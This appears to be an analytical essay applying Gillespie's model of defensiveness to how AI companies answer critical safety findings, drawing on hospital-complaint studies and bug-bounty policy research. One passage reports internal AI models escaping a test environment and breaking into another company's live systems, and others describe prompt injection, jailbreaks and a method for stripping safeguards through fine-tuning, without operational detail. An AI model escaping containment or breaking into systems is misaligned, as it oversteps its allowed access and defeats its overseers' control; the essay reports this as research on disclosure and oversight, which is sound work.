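# Avoiding, delegitimising and limiting: Gillespie's model of defensiveness applied to AI companies' replies to critical safety findings

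## The three layers of defence and the terms they use

In social psychology, defensiveness is people's resistance to information that upsets what they believe or how they wish to appear. In *Disruption, self-presentation and defensive tactics at the threshold of learning* (2020), the psychologist Alex Gillespie sorted this resistance into three layers. In the first, avoiding, people prevent contact with the information. In the second, delegitimising, they undermine its credibility or that of its source. In the third, limiting, they accept it but reduce what follows from it. Researchers have since used the model to study hospital replies to patients, newspaper comments and social media posts. Applying it to AI companies' replies to critical safety findings extends it beyond the settings it was developed or tested in. Critical findings are results from outside a company that show its AI system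 or safety practice to be worse than the company has said or implied.

In an invented example, a company advertises a coding assistant as unable to send customers' files outside their own workspace. A university team hides instructions in a web page, has the assistant read it, and reports that the assistant sent a private file to an outside address in 30 of 200 trials. An avoiding reply might be, "Security is our highest priority, and anyone with concerns can write to our support desk." A delegitimising reply might be, "A competitor funds this group, and its tests are a publicity exercise." A limiting reply might be, "The problem affected an older version in unusual conditions, and we have fixed it." The first reply does not mention the 30 failures. The other two make claims that might be true, since a competitor may really fund the group and the company may really have fixed the fault. The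 layers classify how a reply handles criticism, regardless of whether the company is right.

### From hidden mechanisms to visible tactics

Older research on defensiveness focused on the individual's mind. Sigmund Freud, and later his daughter Anna, described defence mechanisms, unconscious processes by which people cope with thwarted desires. A person might repress an unwelcome fact, isolate it as a one-off, or explain it away. Later experimental work on motivated reasoning and cognitive dissonance kept much the same focus.

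Gillespie thinks this focus has held research back, and Gillespie and Reader (2025), in *The complaint handler's bind*, explain why. Researchers cannot observe an unconscious process directly, and asking people does not help much, because few will admit to being defensive and the honest ones may not know that they are. Individual psychology also does not easily explain why a whole organisation answers its critics in the same way, particularly when the employee who writes the answer did nothing that the critic complained about. Finally, behaviour, rather than private thought alone, causes an organisation to miss a warning.

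They instead study defensive tactics, meaning observable acts or statements that resist unwelcome information, whatever the speaker's private motive. On this view, repression is steering a conversation away from a topic, and it works if the other people present let the topic drop. Saying "It was a one-off" is treated as a way of implying that nobody needs to do anything, rather than as a clue to what the speaker believes. The approach rests on dialogism, a theory that treats communication as social action performed for an audience.

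The shift is especially convenient for studying companies. Engineers, lawyers and press officers may all contribute to a corporate statement, so it is hard to say whose unconscious would be at work in it, but anyone can read the statement and check its date. The word "tactic" unfortunately suggests a plan, which the definition does not require. An employee who sends a stock reply because the job permits nothing else is using a tactic in this sense.

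### The tactics in each layer

Gillespie identified 15 tactics, and Gillespie and Reader describe 11 of them in their summary of the model. *Resistance at the precipice of change*, a 2021 master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, applies the model to posts on the right-wing social media site Parler and adds distracting and dichotomising. The table sets out these 13 tactics with invented examples, all of which concern the report on the coding assistant.

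| Layer | Tactic | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | Avoiding critics | Stays away from critics or shuts them out of the discussion | The company leaves the university team off the guest list for its security briefing |
| Avoiding | Ignoring | Passes over the awkward topic | A post about the assistant's security omits the 30 failures |
| Avoiding | Redirecting | Passes the problem or the blame to someone else | "Please raise this with the maker of the browser" |
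| Avoiding | Distracting | Brings up another issue or the speaker's own good qualities | "We won a security award this year" |
| Avoiding | Denying | Contradicts the criticism without giving reasons | "Our assistant does not leak files" |
| Delegitimising | Stereotyping | Assigns the critic to a group that the audience already holds in low regard | "This is the usual anti-technology crowd" |
| Delegitimising | Stigmatising | Devalues anyone who voices the criticism, often by ridicule | "No serious engineer would say this" |
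| Delegitimising | Distrusting | Attributes an ulterior motive to the critic | "A competitor funds this group" |
| Delegitimising | Relativising | Recasts reported events as opinions or experiences | "We are sorry the team felt the assistant was unsafe" |
| Limiting | Rationalising | Explains the problem in a way that makes it seem not so bad | "Every assistant that reads web pages faces this" |
| Limiting | Placing in the past | Treats the problem as historical | "That was last year's version" |
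| Limiting | Individualising | Treats the problem as peculiar to one person or case | "We have helped the affected customer" |
| Limiting | Dichotomising | Divides the matter into two opposed camps | "You either want useful assistants or you want none" |

The dissertation describes denying as disagreement without reasons or proper engagement. That is why it belongs in the first layer, even though a flat denial at least mentions the charge. A company that publishes logs showing that no file left the workspace is not denying in this sense, because it has given evidence. Its reply is a sound objection if it would also accept the same kind of log as evidence against a favourable result. A sound objection disputes a finding on grounds that others can check and that would count equally against good news.

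The boundaries between layers blur in other places too. Parler users often combined several tactics in a single sentence, and stereotyping and stigmatising depended on the division into "us" and "them" created by dichotomising, which the model places in the last layer. The dissertation concludes that there may be other ways to group the tactics. Coders have handled the overlap differently. Ramos and Castro (2024), in *The climate battles of ideas*, coded 99 readers' comments on climate articles in two Portuguese newspapers by the predominant layer in each comment. Gillespie and Reader allowed a single hospital reply to be coded with several tactics. The second approach looks better for corporate statements, because a company can question a critic's method in one paragraph and announce a fix in the next.

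### Why the layers escalate, and the immune analogy

Gillespie and Reader call the layers "escalating", a word that is easy to misread. Gillespie explains the order most clearly in a companion paper, *Semantic contact and semantic barriers* (2020), in which each layer concedes more to the other side than the one before. Someone who avoids a criticism does not acknowledge that the critic has a point of view. Someone who delegitimises it acknowledges the critic's point of view but dismisses it as uninformed or deceptive. Someone who limits it grants the view some validity, then isolates its implications or explains them away.

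So the criticism gets further with each layer, but the replies do not become more hostile. Ramos and Castro treat full avoidance as the confrontational choice, because it closes down negotiation, and limiting as the less confrontational path. In the invented case, the company that says it has fixed an older version concedes that the university team was right about that version, which is much more than the other two replies concede.

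The order may also be a sequence in time. A company may well ignore a report at first, then question the team once journalists pick the story up, and finally, when others repeat the result, admit the flaw and call it old. The hospital, newspaper and Parler studies cannot show whether this happens, because their coders assessed each reply to a patient, reader's comment or post on its own. To find out, someone would have to follow a single finding through a company's successive replies.

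Gillespie calls the three layers together a "semantic immune system", semantic because it defends against meanings. A body keeps most pathogens out at the skin and has to fight only those that get through, which suggests why a speaker would need a second and a third layer. Gillespie also argues that defensive tactics, like the immune system, adapted over a long history, and that they are products of culture that people take over ready-made, as a press officer does when writing "isolated incident".

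The immune system analogy is misleading about what the organisation attacks. Destroying a pathogen helps the body, but an organisation that neutralises a true report of a flaw still has the flaw. Gillespie starts from the idea that disruptive experiences are opportunities for learning, so the organisation may be repelling exactly what it needs. A closer comparison would be a body rejecting a transplanted kidney.

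Some unwelcome findings are wrong, and resisting those is healthy. The model gives less help with this difficulty, because its three layers classify the resistance without assessing whether the criticism is true. A doctor has independent ways of telling a virus from a donated kidney, but the layers provide no such test for findings.

### The audience

Unlike an immune response, a defensive tactic needs an audience, whose role is central in Gillespie's model. The audience either challenges the tactic or lets it pass, and letting it pass implicitly supports the view being defended. For Gillespie and Reader too, a tactic succeeds if the public accepts it and fails if someone challenges it. Because vigilant audiences punish blunt tactics, speakers move to subtler ones that may go unnoticed.

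The Parler dissertation sampled 25,000 posts from the time of the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when users of the site were talking almost entirely among themselves. The author used software to sort the posts into topics, chose ten topics, and coded the 100 most typical posts in each. Avoiding and delegitimising dominated, often in extreme forms (users portrayed opponents as communists or child abusers), and limiting was less common. By contrast, Gillespie and Reader found that hospital staff, who answer patients in public, almost never denied or stereotyped.

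The theory predicts this contrast, but the contrast is weak evidence for it, because the two groups differ in almost everything else and hospital employees writing in an official capacity have professional reasons to be courteous. A better test would put the same speakers before a friendly audience and then a critical one.

AI companies address several audiences at once, including customers, regulators, investors and outside specialists. A sentence that reassures a customer may seem evasive to a security researcher who knows what it leaves out. Many onlookers also lack the means to expose a tactic. For example, a reader who cannot rerun the 200 trials cannot easily tell whether the fault really was confined to an older version. If Gillespie is right about the push towards subtlety, crude insults should be rare in official statements, and their absence is poor evidence of openness. However,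 a critic who treats every courteous and detailed reply as a subtler form of defence makes the theory impossible to refute.

### Four kinds of outside work

Critical findings come from external evaluators, meaning any person or body outside the company that tests its systems or practices, whether invited or not. The replies a company can plausibly give depend a good deal on how the evaluator became involved.

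In invited testing, the company gives an outside evaluator access to a model before its public release. Most outside evaluation of the leading developers has taken this form, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The evaluator typically works through an interface that accepts inputs and returns the model's outputs, and cannot see the internal systems around the model. External red-teaming, in which outsiders deliberately try to make a system misbehave, counts as invited testing when the company organises it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave credit only for a structured exercise focused solely on external red-teaming.

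Invited evaluators have recently begun to test more than models. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the AI developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment, because the evaluator has access similar to an employee's. Like a pre-release test, it takes place at the company's invitation.

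Uninvited research does not depend on a company granting access. *AI auditing* (2024) surveys audits, some of them invited, by journalists, civil society groups, law firms and governments. Their methods range from technical testing to interviews and legal research. Uninvited researchers choose their own question and publish when they like, but they tend to see only what the public sees, so a company can always answer that they lack the full picture.

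A report of a single flaw is narrower, since it describes one way to make a system fail. Such reports often reach the company through a bug bounty, a scheme that pays for them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* did not count bug bounties as external red-teaming. The distinction also matters for the layers, because a company that repairs the one fault reported may have answered everything the reporter raised, whereas repairing only one of the 30 failures in the invented study would be individualising.

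Investigations after an incident start from harm that has already happened. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the company's internal models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and the incident was so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A company can hardly ignore the topic once its models have broken into another company's systems, but it can still dispute the cause and extent of the incident.

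Some proposals give companies a formal way to dispute findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would give audited companies fixed occasions to correct factual errors in draft findings, supply evidence the auditors missed, and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditors would document those responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. A company that contests a draft under such rules is using the procedure as intended.

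A brief literature search found no study that codes AI companies' replies with Gillespie's scheme. The closest is *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of how organisations red-team generative AI. It reports that testing tends to begin after development is complete, which makes findings expensive to act on. One interviewee described a running joke that the product director and the red team are always on opposite sides. However, these are accounts from inside organisations rather than public replies.

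Gillespie and Reader suggest applying their coding frame to apologies, public debates, formal complaints and boardroom meetings. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) presents a separate instrument for conversations between pilots, which codes how people respond when a colleague voices a safety concern. An AI company's published answer to a critical finding is more like a hospital's published answer to a patient than a conversation between pilots, since the company's and the hospital's answers are both official texts that onlookers can read. The critics are less alike, because patients report what happened to them, while an AI company's critic may be a specialist with results from 200 trials or a contractor who hopes for an invitation next year.

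## How the model fared in a study of hospital replies to complaints

Gillespie and Reader tested the model on Care Opinion, a public website where UK patients and their families describe the care they received and health service staff reply. They randomly sampled 2,500 exchanges from 2007 to 2019, each with one account and one reply. After they removed exchanges that were incomplete, did not clearly pair an account with a reply, or did not concern a patient's care, 2,352 remained. Of the accounts in these exchanges, 991 (42%) contained some criticism, even if the writer also gave praise, and 236 (10%) contained criticism about safety.

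Care Opinion suits the study because both sides of each exchange are public. *Summary of academic research to date on Care Opinion*, by the site's director of research, Munro (2025), cites an earlier automated analysis by Gillespie and Reader of 146,000 accounts. The safety concerns that patients raised in those accounts correlated with hospital death rates, whereas safety reports by staff did not. This suggests that the complaints are informative in aggregate, but it does not show that any particular complaint is right. Gillespie and Reader could not check individual complaints because they worked only from the published exchanges.

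### Building the coding frame

The researchers tested and revised Gillespie's original list of 15 tactics. Three psychology postgraduates coded 240 exchanges in batches of 60. Between batches, the students discussed their disagreements and the researchers adjusted the definitions. The revised list left out three of the original tactics.

Neither denying nor stereotyping appeared in the 240 exchanges, so both dropped out. The closest staff came to a denial was to remark that most people do not report the problem. They were also consistently respectful, although earlier studies had found that hospital staff, among themselves, described complainants as ranting or vexatious. Gillespie and Reader attribute the difference to the public audience.

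Private letters give some support to the idea that hospitals deny complaints more readily when the public can't see the reply. *A qualitative study of National Health Service (NHS) complaint-responses* (McCreaddie, Benwell and Gritti, 2021) examined 59 letters that answered formal complaints in one area of Scotland. Of the 28 letters that gave a verdict, nine rejected the complaint. But formal letters also differ from forum posts in other ways, because a formal complaint calls for a verdict and may end in a lawsuit. The letters also tended to cite medical notes, so many of the rejections were not denials in Gillespie's model, which defines a denial as giving no reasons.

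Some of the hospitals' replies may have been correct. Rhys, Benwell and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the power of language to enhance patient experience*, followed complaints to two trusts in Northern Ireland, the health service bodies that run hospitals and clinics in their areas. One letter rebutted a father's complaint about his baby's care point by point. They criticise the letter for ignoring his distress but accept that it may have been accurate throughout.

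More troublingly, rationalising failed because the coders could not reliably tell rationalisations from reasonable explanations. Staff gave patients many explanations for poor service, including new systems, staff shortages, outbreaks of illness and legal requirements. In one case from Rhys and colleagues, a trust that had missed a spinal fracture on an X-ray explained that an abdominal X-ray is not a standard view for finding such fractures. That could be sound radiology, an excuse, or both. The wording would be the same in each case, so a coder would need a radiologist's help to classify it.

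Coders could not tell whether a reply was explaining a problem away or explaining it fairly, so Gillespie and Reader left the tactic out. This was the right decision for the sake of reliable data, but it means their figures don't show how often hospital staff explained a problem away.

### The six tactics that remained

The final frame has two tactics in each layer. Evading is close to what Gillespie had called ignoring, and psychologising is close to relativising. To measure agreement, the coders applied the frame to another 200 exchanges, of which 185 were usable. The table gives the result as Cronbach's alpha, which reaches 1 when coders agree completely. The last two columns give the strength of each link as a correlation, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The correlations are derived from the results that Gillespie and Reader report for chi-square tests, which check whether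 two features occur together more or less often than chance would produce.

| Layer | Tactic | What coders looked for | Alpha | Replies | Organisational learning | Perceived helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | Redirecting | Asks the patient to contact someone else | 0.95 | 437 (19%) | Less (0.13) | Less (0.12) |
| Avoiding | Evading | Does not address the specific issue | 0.78 | 545 (23%) | Less (0.22) | Less (0.07) |
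| Delegitimising | Psychologising | Places the problem in the patient's mind, as in "you feel" | 0.63 | 234 (10%) | No link | No link |
| Delegitimising | Invalidating | Complains of too little information without trying to get more | 0.86 | 221 (9%) | Less (0.10) | No link |
| Limiting | Closing | Neither passes the feedback on nor invites further contact | 0.92 | 921 (39%) | No link | Less (0.12) |
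| Limiting | Individualising | Helps the one patient without any organisational learning | 0.83 | 377 (16%) | Less (0.08) | More (0.12) |

Gillespie and Reader describe all six as reliable. That is generous for psychologising, since researchers commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.7. The coders disagreed about it fairly often, even after excluding general references to "your experience", which are too common in British healthcare to be worth coding.

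One patient wrote 767 words about cancer surgery that had damaged an organ and about the staff who had dismissed the symptoms. The whole reply was "Thank you for your feedback", a clear case of evading. Another patient complained that the hospital's advice service had not answered an email about an urgent scan, and staff told the patient to raise the matter through that service. A third person complained that the hospital kept sending home an elderly neighbour who had five serious falls in a week. Staff apologised for the delay "that you perceived" in admitting her.

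The definition of invalidating is useful because coders can apply it without knowing whether a complaint is true, which was impossible with rationalising. Accounts on Care Opinion are anonymous, so a hospital may truly be unable to identify the patient or the ward. Coders only had to judge whether staff tried to obtain the information they said they lacked. In one case, a patient reported a dangerous loss of oxygen after someone accidentally turned off the supply. Staff replied that they did not have enough details to comment, and made no visible attempt to get them.

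The counts cover all 2,352 replies, including answers to praise. A bare "Thank you for your kind comment" counts as closing, so the 39% for closing is not the share of complaints that staff dismissed. Every tactic was, however, more common in replies to criticism.

Of the 2,352 replies, 787 (33%) contained an avoiding tactic and 422 (18%) a delegitimising one. For limiting, Gillespie and Reader report 61% but give a count of 1,143, which is 49%. The count is almost certainly correct, because closing and individualising would total only 1,298 replies (55%) even if no reply contained both.

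### How much the hospitals learned

Organisational learning here means a change in how a hospital works that goes beyond helping the person who complained. Staff can report such a change when they post a reply, and they did so in 141 replies (6%), about 134 of which answered criticism. Gillespie and Reader read all 141. Some mentioned changes that were still under discussion, some said that managers had "reminded" staff of a procedure, and others pointed to refurbishment or hiring that the hospital had already planned.

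Only 16 replies (0.68% of the total) described a specific change that the researchers could trace to the patient's account. The hospitals altered a menu, put up a sign, added a magazine to a reading trolley, displayed waiting times and provided a chair for people with bad backs. None of the 16 dealt with misdiagnosis, delays or failures to follow up, although patients often raised these. Hospitals professed a commitment to learning in 276 replies (12%).

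The difference between 141 and 16 is a reason not to take an organisation's word for what it has learned. But 16 is a minimum, because Gillespie and Reader could not see what happened inside the hospitals, and a hospital may have sent a stock reply but fixed the fault without saying so.

For *Why Should Anyone Want to Make Things Better for me Particularly?*, Berry, Skea and colleagues (2025) interviewed patients, health service staff and the site's moderators in Scotland, and found changes that did not appear on the site. In one case, staff were planning an improvement because the same issue had come up several times by different routes. Nobody had recorded it on the site because the work was still under way, and it could not have been credited to any single account. A count of traceable changes will tend to miss this kind of cumulative learning.

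Among the 991 exchanges that began with criticism, staff were less likely to report learning when their reply contained evading, redirecting, invalidating or individualising. Psychologising and closing showed no link. All the links are weak (see the table), and some are partly due to how the categories were defined. Coders looked for individualising in replies that offered help "without" organisational learning, so the two should seldom occur together. But staff reported the learning themselves, and the two evidently did sometimes occur together, since a strict reading of the definition would have produced a much stronger link. Likewise, a reply that does not address the patient's issue can hardly describe a change made in response to it.

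The missing associations for psychologising and closing also need careful interpretation. Coders agreed least about psychologising, and inconsistent coding can hide a real association. They agreed about closing, but the category combines different kinds of reply. A hospital may close the conversation because it is dismissing the complaint, or because it has already made a change, such as putting up a new sign, and sees nothing more to discuss.

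Redirecting could more plausibly reduce learning, because the patient has to submit the complaint again, out of public view, and many will give up. Berry and colleagues found this in the two Scottish health boards they studied. Staff generally took no further action unless the patient got in touch, and some patients would not because they feared that losing their anonymity would affect their care.

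The results give slight support to Gillespie's three layers. If each layer concedes more than the one before, avoiding should go with the least learning, and the two avoiding tactics do have the strongest negative links with learning. But the study covered only six tactics, and one of those two links is partly a product of how the study measured them. Gillespie and Reader also assigned the tactics to layers in advance and did not test whether the tactics group into those layers.

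A defensive reply does not rule out learning from the complaint. McCreaddie and colleagues found seven letters that largely rejected a complaint and then listed changes that the hospital had made or was considering because of it. In one, the health service defended a health visitor whom a mother had criticised over the care of her acutely ill baby. It also announced a review of health visitors' training and gave the mother's complaint as the reason.

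### What readers found helpful

Gillespie and Reader measured helpfulness by whether visitors to Care Opinion gave a reply a thumbs up, as they did for 713 replies (30%). They limited the comparison to the 857 exchanges in which a patient criticised the service and staff reported no learning, because readers strongly preferred replies that reported learning. Redirecting, evading and closing were associated with fewer thumbs up and individualising with more, although the link for evading was only just statistically significant. The measure is crude, because a reply that nobody read counts as unhelpful.

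Gillespie and Reader consider individualising especially harmful because people like it. For example, a patient who is given an appointment after complaining is grateful and stops pressing the hospital to repair its booking system. If the hospital moves that patient up the queue, it delays someone who did not complain.

Treating individualising as defensive seems a little hard on the staff. A patient who needed an appointment and got one is better off, and some complaints concern a single mishap with no wider cause. Individualising does harm when the fault is systemic and the hospital helps one patient instead of fixing it, but a coder who sees only the reply often cannot tell whether this has happened. Still, the finding shows that an audience's approval is a poor guide to whether an organisation has learned anything.

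### The complaint handler's bind

Gillespie and Reader were left with several puzzles. Staff were defensive about things they had not done themselves, and they kept using tactics that readers rated lower. Self-protection does not explain why staff made the effort to arrange individual favours. Loyalty to the health service might explain some of the defensiveness, but not why learning, when it occurred, was confined to matters like signs and chairs.

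The study's own explanation, the complaint handler's bind, begins with the fact that staff must reply to the public because it is their job. Many of the patients want the service to change.

The people who reply to complaints usually cannot change how the hospital works. Only 17% identified themselves as clinical staff, while 52% were managers, coordinators and other non-clinical employees, and the rest did not state a role. Someone in a patient experience office can chase a lost test result, but probably cannot redesign how a laboratory delivers results to every ward.

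Staff also cannot admit in a reply that they are powerless. They might have written that a decision was beyond their remit, or that everyone knew about the problem and nobody had solved it. Earlier research found staff saying such things in private, but Gillespie and Reader found no public reply that did. Replies are supposed to make the hospital look good, and admitting powerlessness would not do that.

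Staff end up writing replies that sound responsive but commit the hospital to nothing. When one patient described a distressing delay and rude staff, the hospital assured them that it acts on all comments, then told them to contact another office if they wanted anyone to look into the matter more fully. Gillespie and Reader call this a double bind because staff face a demand they cannot meet and are not allowed to say so. Colleagues in the same position copy one another's phrases, and the habit may outlast the conditions that produced it.

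If this is right, defensiveness is sometimes a symptom of an organisation's failure to learn, not the cause. Training staff to write warmer replies would then achieve little, because the obstacle is their limited power to act. Homburg and Fürst (2007), in *See no evil, hear no evil, speak no evil*, had already studied how conditions inside companies drive defensive behaviour towards customers' complaints. The bind adds an account of how well-meaning employees come to behave this way.

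The data cannot show whether defensive replies prevent learning, an inability to learn produces defensive replies, or a third factor, most obviously the difficulty of the complaint, produces both. *Why do systems for responding to concerns and complaints so often fail* (Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods, 2021), which drew on 88 interviews in six English health service organisations, found that complaints procedures worked well for simple problems but badly for those involving several departments. Similarly, in the Scottish letters, the health service upheld 7 of 16 complaints about a single issue but only 9 of 35 complex ones. A complex complaint may well lead to both an evasive reply and no change, even if neither causes the other.

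Gillespie and Reader inferred the bind from the replies and from earlier research, without interviewing the people who wrote the replies. Evidence from inside the health service mostly supports the claim that complaint handlers lack power. Complaints teams reported that they lacked status in their organisations in *Making Complaints Count*, a review by the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which hears unresolved complaints. Patients' advocates added that these teams seldom appeared able to challenge clinicians. A complaints manager in Northern Ireland told Rhys and colleagues that complaints generally do not prompt changes.

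The most detailed evidence comes from *Feedback is indeed a dainty dish to set before the Trust*, for which Ramsey, Sheard and colleagues (2023) spent a year observing and interviewing staff at three English trusts. The first trust did not reply on Care Opinion. Its patient experience team was busy with complaints that arrived by other routes, had few chances to influence the wider organisation, and struggled to win over clinicians who feared for their reputations. The second trust sent everyone the same reply.

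At the third trust, more than 890 staff, including every general manager and team leader, could answer patients directly, and the board read critical comments alongside the replies. Staff wrote openly and conversationally. One patient's post helped secure a support group for people who hear voices and led the trust to reconsider its blanket policy of locking doors.

This fits the bind, since replies were open where the people replying had some power to act. However, Ramsey and colleagues chose the three trusts because their styles of reply differed, and the one that replied openly provides mental health and community care while the others run general hospitals. That trust also took about ten years to develop its approach, so a reorganisation alone may not be enough. Open replies did not go with a better overall rating from the health regulator, which rated the trust that sent everyone the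 same reply "good" and the other two "requires improvement".

The bind explains defensiveness in formal letters less well. At one of the Northern Ireland trusts, the manager leading the investigation drafts the letter with the people involved, including the co-director of the service, and an executive director signs it off. Directors can change a service, so if the letters they approve are still defensive, powerlessness cannot be the whole explanation. However, Rhys and colleagues had only three letters from this trust. Staff also told them of an unspoken norm to "protect our staff", which sounds more like loyalty than powerlessness.

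Complaint handlers also sometimes make a reply less defensive. In one case, a doctor conceded in a memo that the care "fell below your expectations". The letter to the patient said instead that it fell below the standard that "would be expected", which no longer implies that the patient had expected too much.

### Patients' complaints and technical reports

Some of the defensive tactics are harder to use against a technical report than against a patient's complaint. A patient usually relies on memory, while the hospital holds the medical notes. An external evaluator can publish the method behind a failure rate, and the company can rerun the trials. A failure rate is hard to recast as a feeling, and a company that says a finding lacks detail can ask for the logs. The bind that hospital complaint handlers face may not apply either, because AI company staff who deal with evaluators may have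 more power to act.

A company can also respond to a reported failure rate by saying that the critic's result is wrong. The coding frame is weakest here because, without the denying and rationalising categories, it has no tested way to classify replies that dispute or explain a finding.

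## Avoiding: findings that get no answer

A company can rerun an outside tester's trials only if the report reaches someone able to do it. The company may have no address for such reports, or its rules may exclude the kind of flaw the tester found. If the tester does submit a report, the company may never answer, may send the tester to another office, or may reply without addressing the finding. All of these keep the company out of contact with criticism, so they have the effect of avoiding. Some also have innocent explanations, and when a company stays silent, outsiders have very little evidence of why.

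### Companies with no channel

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors receive reports of security flaws. They took the vendors from nine lists of AI products kept by the market research firm Gartner. For each vendor, they searched bug bounty platforms, a directory of the contact files that websites post for security researchers, web search results and the vendor's own site.

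They found a reporting channel at 168 vendors (64%) and none at the other 96. About 40% of all the vendors pay for valid reports, 16% accept them without paying, and 8% (21 vendors) give only a contact, such as an email address.

Only 8% of AI model providers, the vendors that attract the most attention, had no channel for reporting flaws, compared with 68% of vendors selling data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suspect that many of the vendors without a channel are young firms that have put growth first. The lack of a channel is bad for a researcher with a flaw to report, but it is weak evidence of defensiveness, since a firm that never set one up was not resisting any particular finding.

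### What the channels accept

Only 48 vendors (18%) explicitly mention AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues extracted 422 passages about AI flaws from those policies. Two of the researchers independently coded a random 100 passages and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The table shows how often the policies accept or exclude some of the main types of flaw.

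| Type of flaw | What happens | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Someone reads data they have no right to see | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | Someone acts beyond their permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | An outsider copies the model or its private details | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | An attacker's text takes control of the model | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | The model produces dangerous content or unsafe code | 10 | 12 |
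| Jailbreaking | A user gets round the model's safety rules with a crafted prompt | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | The model presents false information as fact | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. The invented report on the coding assistant would be in scope at most of these companies because it concerns hidden instructions and private files, but a report that a chatbot gives children dangerous advice often would not be.

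One possible explanation is that companies would rather hear about threats to their own property than about harm to other people. Piao and colleagues think vendors accept reports of model extraction so consistently because their intellectual property is at risk. But the accepted flaws are also the ones with a clear test and a clear repair. It is easy to test whether a stranger can open a customer's file, whereas people can disagree about whether an answer on dieting is harmful.

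The vendors' stated reasons for exclusion vary in quality. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected of a model, and five said that such results do not reproduce reliably. Google excludes jailbreaks partly on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session. That is sensible when an adult gets a chatbot to write a rude poem, but it is a poor reason when the user is a suicidal 13-year-old, because the user is then the person at risk.

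Harm from content also makes up a large share of publicly reported incidents. Piao and colleagues matched their vendors to 320 incidents in a public database and found that 41% involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. Only 5% of the vendors accept reports on such issues. The database relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably overstates the share of newsworthy incidents.

The study sorts the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors (17%) explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports, and eight, including OpenAI, sent AI issues to a separate channel without a reward. The 115 "silent" vendors (44%) have a reporting channel but do not mention AI. The remaining 103 (39%) are labelled "restrictive", which is slightly unfair because 96 of them have no channel and only seven explicitly refuse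 AI reports.

A company's policy may also differ from its practice. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, counts as silent, yet it has fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. Policies also change quickly. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, and some of the rules they describe have changed since.

### Legal risk to uninvited testers

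A company could also punish uninvited researchers for the testing itself. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over unauthorised access to a computer. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), AI developers could use the Act against researchers who access a model in an unintended way, although its application to attacks on AI models is complicated. The paper proposed a safe harbour, a company's public promise not to sue people who test in good faith. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported in a summary of the paper that none of the seven leading developers surveyed offered comprehensive protection. It added that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws.

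Suspending a critic's account is about as close as a company can come to what Gillespie calls avoiding critics. But in the company's logs, a researcher probing a chatbot for weapons instructions looks much like someone who wants a weapon, so a company that suspends both may not know which is which. This is a good argument for safe harbours, because a company that publishes one tells researchers in advance how to identify themselves.

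Protection has improved, at least in written policy. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that do not. In January 2026 the bug bounty platform HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties pursue them. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a researcher testing an application built on another firm's model may be only partly protected.

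No company can waive criminal law, either. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) warns that research involving deception can carry criminal risk under anti-fraud laws. That complicates research on how chatbots treat children, because the obvious method is for an adult to open an account and pose as a child.

### Silence and referral

Some researchers record in their papers what happened after they reported a flaw. In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) built a jailbreak that worked on nearly all the models they tested. They based it on a method that had been public on Reddit for more than seven months. They reported the jailbreak to several leading providers through official channels. Several never responded, and others said the flaw was outside the scope of their bounty programmes and suggested reporting it elsewhere.

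*Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2023) was reported to OpenAI and Google in December 2023 and to the Chinese developer DeepSeek in June 2025, but none of the three formally acknowledged the report. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two reports to Anthropic's user-safety address, in April and May 2026, that received no meaningful feedback. The team found no other way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic, so it wrote to individual researchers there, one of whom answered. OpenAI's support staff thanked the team and passed the findings on.

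Anthropic did not answer these researchers, which is surprising because Piao and colleagues list it among the nine active supporters and quote its policy as seeking "any reports on model safety concerns". The researchers may have missed the right form, or the company may have read the report and not replied.

Reports sometimes get prompt attention. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) describes a way to strip a model's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train the model further. The researchers told OpenAI about it on 17 January 2025 and filed a formal security bug six days later. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and paid a bounty on 21 February. Anthropic also confirmed that it understood the problem.

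Nobody can calculate a response rate from these papers. Fire and colleagues do not say how many companies they contacted, and researchers may be more inclined to mention a snub than a routine acknowledgement. Researchers also sent their reports through different channels, including a user-safety address and formal bug bounty programmes, and the channel may influence whether a company replies more than its attitude does.

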